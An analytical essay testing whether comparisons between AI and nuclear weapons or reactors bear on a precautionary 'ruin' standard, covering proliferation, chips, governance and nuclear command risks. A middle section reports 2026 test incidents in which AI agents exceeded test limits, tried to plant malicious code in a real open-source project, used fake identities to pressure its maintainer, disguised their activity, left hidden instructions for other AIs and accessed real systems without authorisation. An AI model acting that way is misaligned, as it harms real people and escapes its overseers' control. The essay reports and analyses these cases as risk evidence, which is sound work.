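In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* (2024), the security researchers Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argue that AI is more like nuclear winter than a nuclear attack. In a nuclear winter, a disturbance passes through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. They object to treating AI like the sudden, extreme effects of an attack, because similar all-or-nothing thinking drove some of the worst dynamics of the arms race. They point to harms that are already happening: disinformation that spreads distrust, social media algorithms that increase polarisation, and synthetic media that weaken democratic life.

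This comparison is about how harm spreads through whole systems. It doesn't extend to irreversibility, because societies can recover from distrust and polarisation, even if it takes a long time. The comparison is useful because the toll of a nuclear winter would depend partly on how governments responded, for example by sharing food. If AI does harm in a similar way, the outcome would also depend heavily on institutions, and nobody could predict it from the technology alone.

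Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack are a little unfair to the 2023 statement, which refers to nuclear war without singling out its immediate effects. The famine caused by nuclear winter after a large war could also kill far more people than the explosions.

Slow disruption could also become irreversible without any single catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI systems because competitors who do so move faster. People gradually lose the skills needed to take over again, and switching the systems off comes to threaten their livelihoods. Each step looks sensible at the time, so there may be no moment comparable to the Trinity test when someone like Compton could ask for the odds and call a halt.

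## Where AI resembles the bomb and where it does not

Most critics of the nuclear comparison focus on policy, and many doubt that inspections and export controls could contain AI as they have helped to contain the bomb. For the ruin test, a difference between AI and the bomb matters only if it changes how far harm could spread or whether people could undo it. Some differences that make AI seem less like a weapon are not reassuring by that standard.

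### One main use or thousands

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, deny that AI is a weapon. They were responding to AI leaders such as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who has pointed to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, as a guide for governing AI. They argue that the bomb is by far the most important use of fission in world politics and that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI is useful in almost every industry. They would rather model AI governance on organisations that set standards for things many people use, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

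The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). The US Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The analyst Ben Thompson had argued that the government would have every reason to destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons. Patel replied that AI is less like nuclear weapons than industrialisation, which had thousands of uses. Free societies regulated particular dangerous uses rather than giving governments the right to seize factories. He wants similar rules against destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and limits on what governments can do with it.

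These are good reasons not to copy nuclear treaties, but they do not show that harm from AI would stay local. If banks, hospitals and power companies all relied on the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect them all at once. Taleb and his co-authors saw the same danger in growing a single crop almost everywhere. Industrialisation has also caused global harm, because its emissions have warmed the planet.

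Patel's approach also depends on learning from mistakes, because regulators often discover which uses are dangerous only after people get hurt. The historian Yuval Noah Harari says people needed a century or more of terrible experiments, including imperialism and Nazism, to adapt to industrial technology, and might not survive learning that way again (Taylor, 2023, *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*). Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone could still learn from the worst mistake with AI.

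A compromise would be to apply the nuclear comparison only to the parts of AI that resemble weapons, as the journalist Derek Thompson suggested in an interview with Jack Clark of Anthropic. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that those parts would be difficult to separate from the rest, because an AI system that helps scientists develop drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. A nuclear power station, by contrast, can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The article overstates this difference, because centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, though inspectors can at least measure the enrichment.

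### Scarce chips and easy copies

Klyman and Piliero think AI resembles the bomb in one important way, in that both need scarce physical inputs. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, and AI developers need advanced chips. They write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

Horowitz and Kahn do not think chips are scarce in the same way. They accept that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own.

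Both pairs of authors could be right, because controls on chips can delay the spread of AI without preventing it. Horowitz and Kahn themselves say that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up. Competitors catch up partly because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. So no fixed number of chips is equivalent to the fissile material a bomb needs. Training a model also doesn't use up the chips, so a data centre can use them to train another.

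A trained model is easy to copy. Other governments are likely to notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but a model is a file, which is easier to move unnoticed. Klyman and Piliero argue that very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further on dangerous data. When they wrote in 2024, many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download. Governments may not want to stop models from spreading. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, the Trump administration supports open models largely because it wants the world to adopt American AI instead of Chinese.

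Releasing an AI model for anyone to download is harder to reverse than building a bomb. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, but nobody can track down every copy of a file. In this respect an open model is somewhat like a modified plant that has escaped into the wild. The plant reproduces without help, though, while someone has to download the model and pay for the chips and electricity to run it. Even if the release is permanent, it could cause ruin only if someone were able to do irreversible damage with the model, and defenders can download it too.

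Easy copying matters to the ruin test mainly because it increases the number of people who could make a terrible decision. If *k* holders of a technology each have an independent yearly chance *q* of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If nine holders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.9%. If 10,000 holders each have a one-in-a-million chance, it is about 1%. The larger group would therefore be slightly more dangerous, even though each member was a thousand times less likely to cause a catastrophe. This assumes that any one holder could cause the catastrophe alone. A government with thousands of warheads might be able to, but nobody has shown that the owner of an open AI model could.

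### Slow adoption, fast actions

Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI, by contrast, becomes gradually more valuable to a country as it improves, like engines or electricity. They accept that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

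The effects of AI may also arrive more slowly. Hiroshima made the power of the bomb obvious at once, whereas electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through the economy. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that even a powerful AI system might change little until businesses and armies learn to use it.

Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but it can also hide the point at which AI becomes dangerous. After the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. Governments will probably have less evidence than that when a rival builds the first superintelligence.

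Nuclear war also has a fast part, the missiles, and a slow part, the famine. But nobody can remove the soot that causes the famine once it is in the stratosphere, whereas people can stop using an AI system that is causing harm, unless they depend on it so much that stopping would do more damage.

### Who makes the decision

Harari objects to the nuclear comparison mainly because he thinks AI can decide things on its own, which no earlier tool could do. In the speech that Taylor reported, he said that "atom bombs could not make decisions" and that a human chose to bomb Hiroshima.

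An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, can choose steps that its operators did not foresee, which a bomb cannot do. The contrast is not complete, because people still decide to build an AI system, connect it to the internet and give it a goal. Simpler devices, such as landmines, can also act without a fresh order. According to the Modern War Institute essay, nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, while AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people who made it.

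For the ruin test, this affects who can interrupt the harm. Anyone in a nuclear chain of command can refuse to go along, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, and replacing those people with AI would remove that check. Patel hopes that AI systems with firm morals of their own could refuse as Petrov did, and as East German border guards did in 1989. He recognises that whoever gave the order might see that refusal as a failure of alignment.

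### What the 2026 tests showed

In July 2026, AI agents took harmful actions against real people without being asked to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, had asked seven models to hack into simulated networks. It left their internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents exceeded the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five.

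In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team discovered the incident through unusual traffic on Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within about an hour.

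The incident shows several ways that harm from AI could spread. Open-source code can be reused in many other programs, so one successful insertion might affect people who had never heard of the project. Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. A nuclear warhead can't cause others to launch by communicating with them, although its explosion may lead people to launch more.

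None of the serious attempts succeeded, and AISI found no real-world harm from them. It acknowledged that its own choices had partly made the behaviour possible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the task without exceeding its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits in some runs where they had all the information they needed. AISI warned that only human vigilance had stopped several of the attempts, and that this might not stop a more capable agent.

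Mythos 5 may have thought that its targets were imaginary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

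This is discouraging for Patel's hope that AI systems could act like Petrov. Petrov doubted the warning and acted on his doubt, whereas Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked and still attack. Better moral judgment would not be enough unless it also governed the model's actions. AISI (2026) points out that the problem extends beyond tests, because people increasingly give models long tasks to do unsupervised.

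An AI incident can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which suggests that such incidents were rare in its records. The scan doesn't show how common they would be if more people gave agents the same freedom.

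AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network did so only in April.

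Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per successful attack, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. Scarce chips are little protection at these prices, because anyone with access to the model and a way around its safeguards could afford an attack. OpenAI can limit access to its own models, but nobody could limit access to an open model with similar abilities.

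The test provides less evidence about spread than about ability. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was trying to stop the models, that the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Internet access was off, so the models could not have moved on to another organisation. Harm would have to spread from one organisation to another many times to become systemic. However, AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", so the models may be able to do more than the test measured.

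None of this is evidence of irreversible harm. Organisations can usually recover from a cyberattack by restoring backups and replacing damaged equipment. Attacks on power, payments and food distribution in many countries at once could cause the kind of cascade that researchers fear after a nuclear war, and could kill large numbers of people. But this would count as ruin only if something also prevented the survivors from ever rebuilding.

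### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

AI could also contribute to ruin by making nuclear war more likely. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, then researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought armed drone swarms were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, because existing weapons of mass destruction can kill more cheaply. They were more worried about militaries using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems. Their threshold for a global catastrophe was a million deaths across several regions, which is far below ruin.

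Research from King's College London drew wide attention to this danger in February 2026. Language models making the decisions in simulated international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). The models were already in charge, so the figure does not measure how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons.

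Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war and is not the ethicist of the same name, replies to such studies in the AI Frontiers article. He argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because enemies could manipulate the system's inputs and there are no past nuclear wars from which it could learn. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear attack. Singer thinks they agreed easily because political leaders don't give up the most important decision of their lives. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions.

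He is probably right about most leaders in normal times, but a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has a reason to delegate in advance. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system designed to pass on the authority to launch if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. The Modern War Institute essay, which gives both examples, also cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who warns that promises to keep a human in control often leave unclear whether AI may assess warnings of an attack or recommend targets. A president could make the final decision and still rely on an AI system's account of what was happening.

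Singer thinks AI is making nuclear war more likely because of how it affects people. Leaders who believe that second place in AI means total defeat will feel less secure as the race goes on. They may also misjudge their own AI systems and their enemy's, which are much harder to count than ships or warheads. Singer also worries that leaders will have less time to decide. Governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of attack and choose a response. Hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre around sensors could reduce this to less than 10 minutes. Singer says AI-enabled guidance helps make these missiles possible, though other technologies do too.

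AI could also weaken the safeguards that have worked before. Independent satellites and radars exposed the false alarm of 1979, but that check would fail if an enemy used AI to insert convincing false data into several of them at once. AI that could track missile submarines would also put the governments that rely on them under more pressure to launch early.

AI could also reduce the danger by improving early warning and creating decoys that help hide submarines. Uncertainty could make leaders more cautious, since a government that can't be sure where its enemy's weapons are has less reason to strike first. Nobody knows whether the dangers would outweigh these benefits.

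Even a modest increase in the risk of nuclear war would matter. If AI raised the yearly chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1%, the chance of at least one war in a century would rise from 39% to 63%. If each war had a one-in-200 chance of ending in ruin, the chance of ruin over the century would double from about 0.25% to 0.5%. AI would then have contributed to ruin without spreading harmfully itself, because the harm would come from the smoke and the breakdown of trade.

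### The features side by side

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | What it means for the ruin test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route of spread | Smoke, retaliation, loss of trade | Networks, shared software, reliance on the same models | Both could do systemic harm |
| Speed | Missiles within half an hour, famine over one or two years | Agents can act quickly, but adoption may take years | People may have time to correct AI, unless they depend on it |
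| Who must decide | Leaders and military crews | Developers and users, with some choices left to the system | Fewer people may be able to stop the harm |
| Ease of copying | Every weapon needs new fissile material | Anyone with the file can copy a model | An open release is practically irreversible, but its harm may not be |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, mainly for building the best models | Controls on chips buy time |
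| Main use | Military | Almost every industry | One flaw could affect many sectors |
| Acts by itself | No, apart from automated launch systems | Yes, as in the July 2026 incident | Harm can start without an order to cause it |
| Evidence of irreversible harm | Disputed forecasts | None from the 2026 incidents and tests | Neither has caused ruin so far |

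## Whether comparing AI with weapons instead of reactors changes the verdict

AI resembles a nuclear reactor in some ways and a nuclear weapon in others. The reactor comparison can suggest that governments should weigh AI's harms against its benefits, while the weapon comparison can suggest that precaution should come first. A comparison gives little support to either conclusion unless the resemblance concerns how harm spreads or whether people could recover from it.

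### Two arguments from resemblance

The reactor argument has four steps:

1. AI is like a nuclear reactor.
2. Harm from a reactor stays local, and engineers understand the risk well enough to estimate it.
3. So harm from AI stays local, and engineers can estimate that risk too.
4. Therefore governments should weigh AI's costs against its benefits.

The bomb argument has the same shape:

1. AI is like the bomb.
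2. Harm from nuclear weapons could spread across the world and be irreversible.
3. So harm from AI could spread across the world and be irreversible.
4. Therefore precaution is decisive.

Both arguments are missing the premise that AI shares the feature that led to the verdict on reactors or weapons. AI and reactors both have civilian uses and can both fail by accident, but neither similarity keeps harm local. Rival governments are racing to build AI as they once raced to build the bomb, but a race doesn't make harm widespread or permanent.

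In *Nassim Nicholas Taleb & Scott Patterson* (Ferriss, 2023), a podcast interview, Taleb explained why he finds reactors acceptable. He said a risk has thin tails if people can spread it out and insure it, as they could with a thousand reactors instead of one. He would even let small reactors blow up, because ten are unlikely to fail together and each would do limited damage. His co-author Rupert Read still disagrees with him about nuclear power.

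The reactor argument holds only if AI systems fail independently, and they may not. Suppose a thousand reactors each have an independent 1% chance of failing. About ten will fail, and almost never more than 20, so an insurer can set a price. Now suppose a thousand hospitals use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that disables it everywhere. The average number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. Comparing AI to reactors cannot show that AI systems would fail independently.

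Insurance is also a rougher guide than Taleb suggests. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what US reactor owners have to pay after an accident, because private insurers would not cover the worst cases.

Comparing AI with nuclear weapons has a different weakness, which is that irreversibility is the least certain part of the case against the weapons. Survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, and an argument that applies the same claim of irreversibility to AI has to address that doubt. The obstacles to recovery would also differ. Survivors of a nuclear war would face cold, hunger and the loss of industry, whereas people recovering from an AI disaster might face a system they could no longer switch off. The history of nuclear weapons contains no evidence about how likely that is.

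### Applying the test directly

The comparisons may be unnecessary. Taleb and colleagues did not condemn genetically modified crops for resembling some other danger. They looked at how the plants spread and how many people eat them. The same approach gives a shorter argument about AI:

1. Harm from advanced AI could spread until it affected everyone.
2. That harm could be irreversible.
3. Therefore precaution is decisive.

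This argument depends on its two premises, not on any of the nuclear comparisons.

The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues similarly that a technology humanity might not survive is a credible near-term risk even if the chance of developing it within a decade is only 1%. If the technology, once built, had a one-in-ten chance of ending in ruin, the overall chance of ruin would be 0.1%, which is still too high to treat as zero. But the essay's conclusion is milder than the ruin test's, since it calls for urgent research and investment in precautionary measures.

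Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that "AI" is too imprecise a name for something that might kill everyone. He breaks risk into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what it could affect, and the vulnerability is how badly those things would be harmed. Benthall accepts that the exposure could be enormous, up to every human life from the disaster until the sun burns out, but he objects that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is.

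This is a fair objection to any verdict on AI as a whole. A spam filter, a program that designs drugs and an agent that controls a power grid connect to the world in different ways, just as one warhead and all the world's arsenals would do different amounts of harm. Even if analysts can recognise a systemic risk without knowing exactly what will go wrong, they still need to know which AI system is involved and what it connects to.

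Another difficulty is that harm from AI might build up slowly. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, suggests that many people who debate AI safety have too narrow a view of how an existential threat could arise, and counts widespread loss of human autonomy as such a threat. AI might also cause many small disruptions that each weaken institutions a little, until they collapse permanently under a shock they could once have survived.

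The ruin test is poorly suited to slow damage. Taleb and colleagues argue that small shocks do not usually add up, because anything they could wear down would not have lasted. A coffee cup survives the millions of small earthquakes each year but breaks in one large one. That reasoning holds for shocks a thing has already survived many times. Courts, elections and schools have no such history with AI, so small harms to them might accumulate.

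### Evidence before any disaster

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reply that there is no record of AI catastrophes to study, so evidence has to come from other technologies. Kolt (2024) calls the high-impact risks of unsafe AI "algorithmic black swans" and argues that they are hard to predict because technological progress is too. Larger models trained on more data have gained new abilities, such as translating languages and answering bar exam questions.

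Taleb and colleagues do not think a record is necessary. In their view, evidence of ruin always comes too late to prevent it, so people have to reason from theories of how harm spreads. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read adds that for threats whose downside is indefinitely bad, precaution is often necessary in its own right rather than a second-best substitute for scientific confidence.

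Comparisons can also mislead experts in the familiar technology. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry. Predicting correctly whether the bomb would work required nuclear physics rather than the obvious comparison with ordinary explosives.

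Nielsen also imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sand is magnesium with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release oxygen, so a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. With no past disaster or similar case to learn from, the inhabitants could discover the danger only by understanding the chemistry.

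This example also shows a gap in Taleb and colleagues' argument that the Earth's long survival shows some risks to be practically zero. Nielsen points out that random events produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand a material can search for the dangerous ones. The Earth's record is therefore weak evidence about the risks of things people design.

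Some philosophers think the danger from AI is too speculative for any of this reasoning. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes Anandi Hattiangadi, a fellow researcher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm. She says there is no basis for claiming that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030, because nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to perform to build a smarter one. Häggström replies that, by the same reasoning, nobody could expect any invention before knowing how to make it. Hattiangadi's point counts against confident dates, but the ruin test depends only on whether something could happen.

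Comparisons are still useful for showing how a particular kind of harm works. Taleb and colleagues use the nineteenth-century potato famine to illustrate the danger of relying on a single crop. To apply that lesson to AI, researchers would have to find out how many people and organisations rely on the same few models, and they could start now.

### What Taleb and his co-authors have said about AI

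Searches found no work in which Taleb applies the ruin test to AI, and briefer searches found none by his co-authors Rupert Read, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam. Their 2014 paper does not mention AI. In February 2026 Taleb warned that the rise in AI shares depended too heavily on a few companies and that software firms might go bankrupt, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. That warning concerned investors' losses rather than ruin for humanity.

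In the 2023 interview, AI came up only when Taleb called a start-up based on language models a trap for investors. He ranked pandemics first among fat-tailed dangers, with wars a close second. But some examples he gave Ferriss suggest how his reasoning would apply to AI.

When someone dies of COVID-19, their neighbour's chance of dying from it goes up, whereas a drowning in a swimming pool doesn't change the neighbour's chance of drowning. A chatbot that gives one patient bad advice is like the pool, as long as it doesn't give everyone the same advice. An agent that plants malicious code in widely used software is more like the virus. AI can therefore do both kinds of harm, and a single verdict on all AI harm would be wrong for one kind.

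Taleb at first wanted to wait and see how the COVID-19 vaccines turned out. After about a billion people had received an injection, he reasoned that even a slow-acting harm would have shown up early in a few of them. A similar record of AI use would be reassuring about harms that affect users one at a time, but much less so about a failure that affects everyone at once, because such a failure might have no early cases.

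### Four combinations

Nuclear weapons may or may not be able to cause ruin, and the same is true of AI, so there are four possible cases.

| | AI could cause ruin | AI could not cause ruin |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons could cause ruin** | Precaution decides for both, and the comparison gives the right answer | Precaution decides only for weapons, and the comparison makes AI look too dangerous |
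| **Nuclear weapons could not cause ruin** | Precaution decides only for AI, and the comparison makes AI look too safe | Ordinary costs and benefits decide for both |

Within each column, the verdict on AI is the same in every row. Whether nuclear weapons could cause ruin affects only whether the comparison happens to suggest the correct verdict.

The comparison might still be weak evidence if AI is more likely to be capable of causing ruin when nuclear weapons are. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI could cause ruin if nuclear weapons could, and a 20% chance if they could not. If both possibilities for nuclear weapons are equally likely, the chance for AI is 30%. Learning which is true would move it to 40% or 20%, but precaution applies to any genuine possibility of ruin, so the verdict would be the same at all three figures.

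The bottom-left case, where AI could cause ruin and nuclear weapons could not, matters most for anyone who uses nuclear weapons as a warning about AI. Nuclear weapons would fail the ruin test if little soot reached the stratosphere, or if survivors would always rebuild. AI could still cause ruin in a way that weapons cannot, for example if a system escaped human control and prevented people from ever regaining it. People might miss this if they assumed that AI fails the test because nuclear weapons do.

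The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described how a technology could also be worse than the bomb by being easier to make. If physicists had discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons, he suggests, thousands of people could have built one, and some would have used it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people become much better at policing and at cooperating worldwide.

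Nielsen's figures show that the bomb is hard to build for reasons other than energy. The energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. The weapons designer Ted Taylor claimed that he could make a crude bomb with some high explosive, a few things from a hardware store and about a dozen kilograms of plutonium oxide, which is the ingredient such a builder lacks.

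AI that could do irreversible damage and that anyone could copy would have no such bottleneck. Nielsen considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and describes an alternative in which no likely discovery would make the end of civilisation almost inevitable.

### Licensing, inspection and the Baruch Plan

Nuclear history is more useful for choosing a remedy than for reaching a verdict, because it shows what governments have been willing to accept.

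To get a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the owner of an American reactor has to show that the plant meets the commission's safety rules. The burden of proof is on the applicant, as it would be under the ruin test, but the applicant doesn't have to show near-certain safety. If 400 reactors each had a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of core damage, one of them would suffer it about every 25 years. Countries can survive that, so licensing at this standard would suit AI systems whose failures stayed local, but it would be far too weak for systems where a single failure could cause ruin.

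International inspectors can separate reactors from bombs partly because they can measure uranium and plutonium. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, who doubted that a body like the IAEA would fit AI. Governments developed the bomb and kept control of it, but private companies lead AI research. The report puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. It recommends building up shared norms gradually instead of expecting a ready-made equivalent of the nuclear treaties.

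The Baruch Plan of 1946 went much further than inspection. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, beginning with uranium mines. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. The plan stalled, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

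The Baruch Plan was the closest that governments came to stopping the spread of the bomb before an arms race began. They have kept the weapons ever since, and the United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion on its nuclear forces over ten years, according to the Federation of American Scientists. This suggests that governments are unlikely to give up a powerful technology while a rival might keep it. It doesn't show that keeping the bomb was safe, and a ban on dangerous AI could likewise be the right policy and still fail.

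Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety, applies the instruction not to act in its strictest form. In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he says a pause is not enough and calls for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. He argues that controlling it would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however advanced AI becomes and whoever tries to attack or misuse it.

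The argument from repeated exposure also applies to bans. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone would break the ban and build superintelligence, the ban would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. A broken ban would not in itself be ruin, though, so even a ban that eventually failed would postpone the danger.

Besides doing nothing, Taleb and colleagues accept changing a plan so that ruin is no longer possible, or putting up barriers that keep harm local. For AI, this could mean building systems for narrow tasks, keeping the controls of power grids off shared networks, or having banks and hospitals use different models. These measures would work best against failures that spread through existing connections, and less well against a system that could get around the barriers.

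Enforcing a ban could also conflict with the paper's preference for removing dangers instead of adding measures against them. Not building superintelligence removes a danger, but checking that nobody builds it might require far more surveillance. A government with that much power could become a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, which might itself count as ruin.

### Normal technology and unlikely disasters

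Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI is more like electricity or the internet than like nuclear weapons. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to change the economy, which leaves time to find and correct mistakes. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

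Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose non-proliferation as a policy for AI. If only a few companies could offer advanced models, everyone would rely on the same ones, so in this case the danger of a shared flaw is a reason not to restrict AI. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance by better defending the systems that attackers would target.

Their case is strong for harms that people can correct. To satisfy the ruin test, they would also have to show that slow adoption makes every serious failure correctable. The agents that attacked real targets during the British tests of July 2026 did not need businesses to adopt them first, although people stopped them in time. If a system could do irreversible damage, one careless user might be enough to cause it.

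The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks the heavier burden of proof should fall on people who dismiss possible disasters. Price was responding to an editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present harms, whereas he wants people to work on both.

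He points out that good institutions already treat errors differently depending on how much harm they do. Emergency departments accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management had aimed for a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real chance at about one in 100.

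Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide to how much risk might be acceptable. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as an upper limit for AI that could threaten the whole species. That limit is 30 times stricter than the threshold in the story about Arthur Compton and the atmosphere, and about a million times lower than the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's range for the risk of extinction from AI. But Price does not say what would correspond to one flight, and the limit's strictness depends greatly on whether it applies to each year or to each new model.

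Price keeps his low bar from letting in every imaginable disaster by paying attention to people with relevant expertise. In AI they include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, though Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides. His rule is less demanding than the ruin test, since taking a risk seriously may lead to research or regulation instead of a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the rule and still prefer resilience, but they would need to be almost certain that they were right before setting the risk aside altogether.

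### The risks of going without AI

Giving up advanced AI could also be dangerous, because the technology might help prevent pandemics or wars. Taleb and colleagues faced a similar objection from people who said genetically modified crops would prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues compared this argument to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and said there were safer ways to feed people, such as turning less American corn into ethanol for fuel.

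That reply is good when a safer alternative exists or when the benefit is ordinary, such as higher incomes. It is not enough if AI would reduce another risk of ruin. Taleb himself compared two risks for vaccines and decided that COVID-19 was the greater one. For AI, as for nuclear disarmament, we have to compare the total chance of ruin under each choice.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 2% chance of ruin each century from causes other than AI. Suppose also that AI would permanently cut this to 1%, but that building it now carries a one-off 5% chance of ruin. If developers waited 50 years, better methods would lower that one-off chance to 1%.

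| | Ruin within 100 years | Ruin within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never build advanced AI | 2% | 18% |
| Build it now | 6% | 14% |
| Build it in 50 years | 2.5% | 11% |

Over one century, never building AI is the safest choice, because building it carries a 5% risk and could at most eliminate the 2% background risk. Over a thousand years, a permanent ban becomes the worst choice, because humanity goes without AI's protection in every century. Waiting to build AI does nearly as well as a ban over one century, and better than both a ban and building now over a thousand years.

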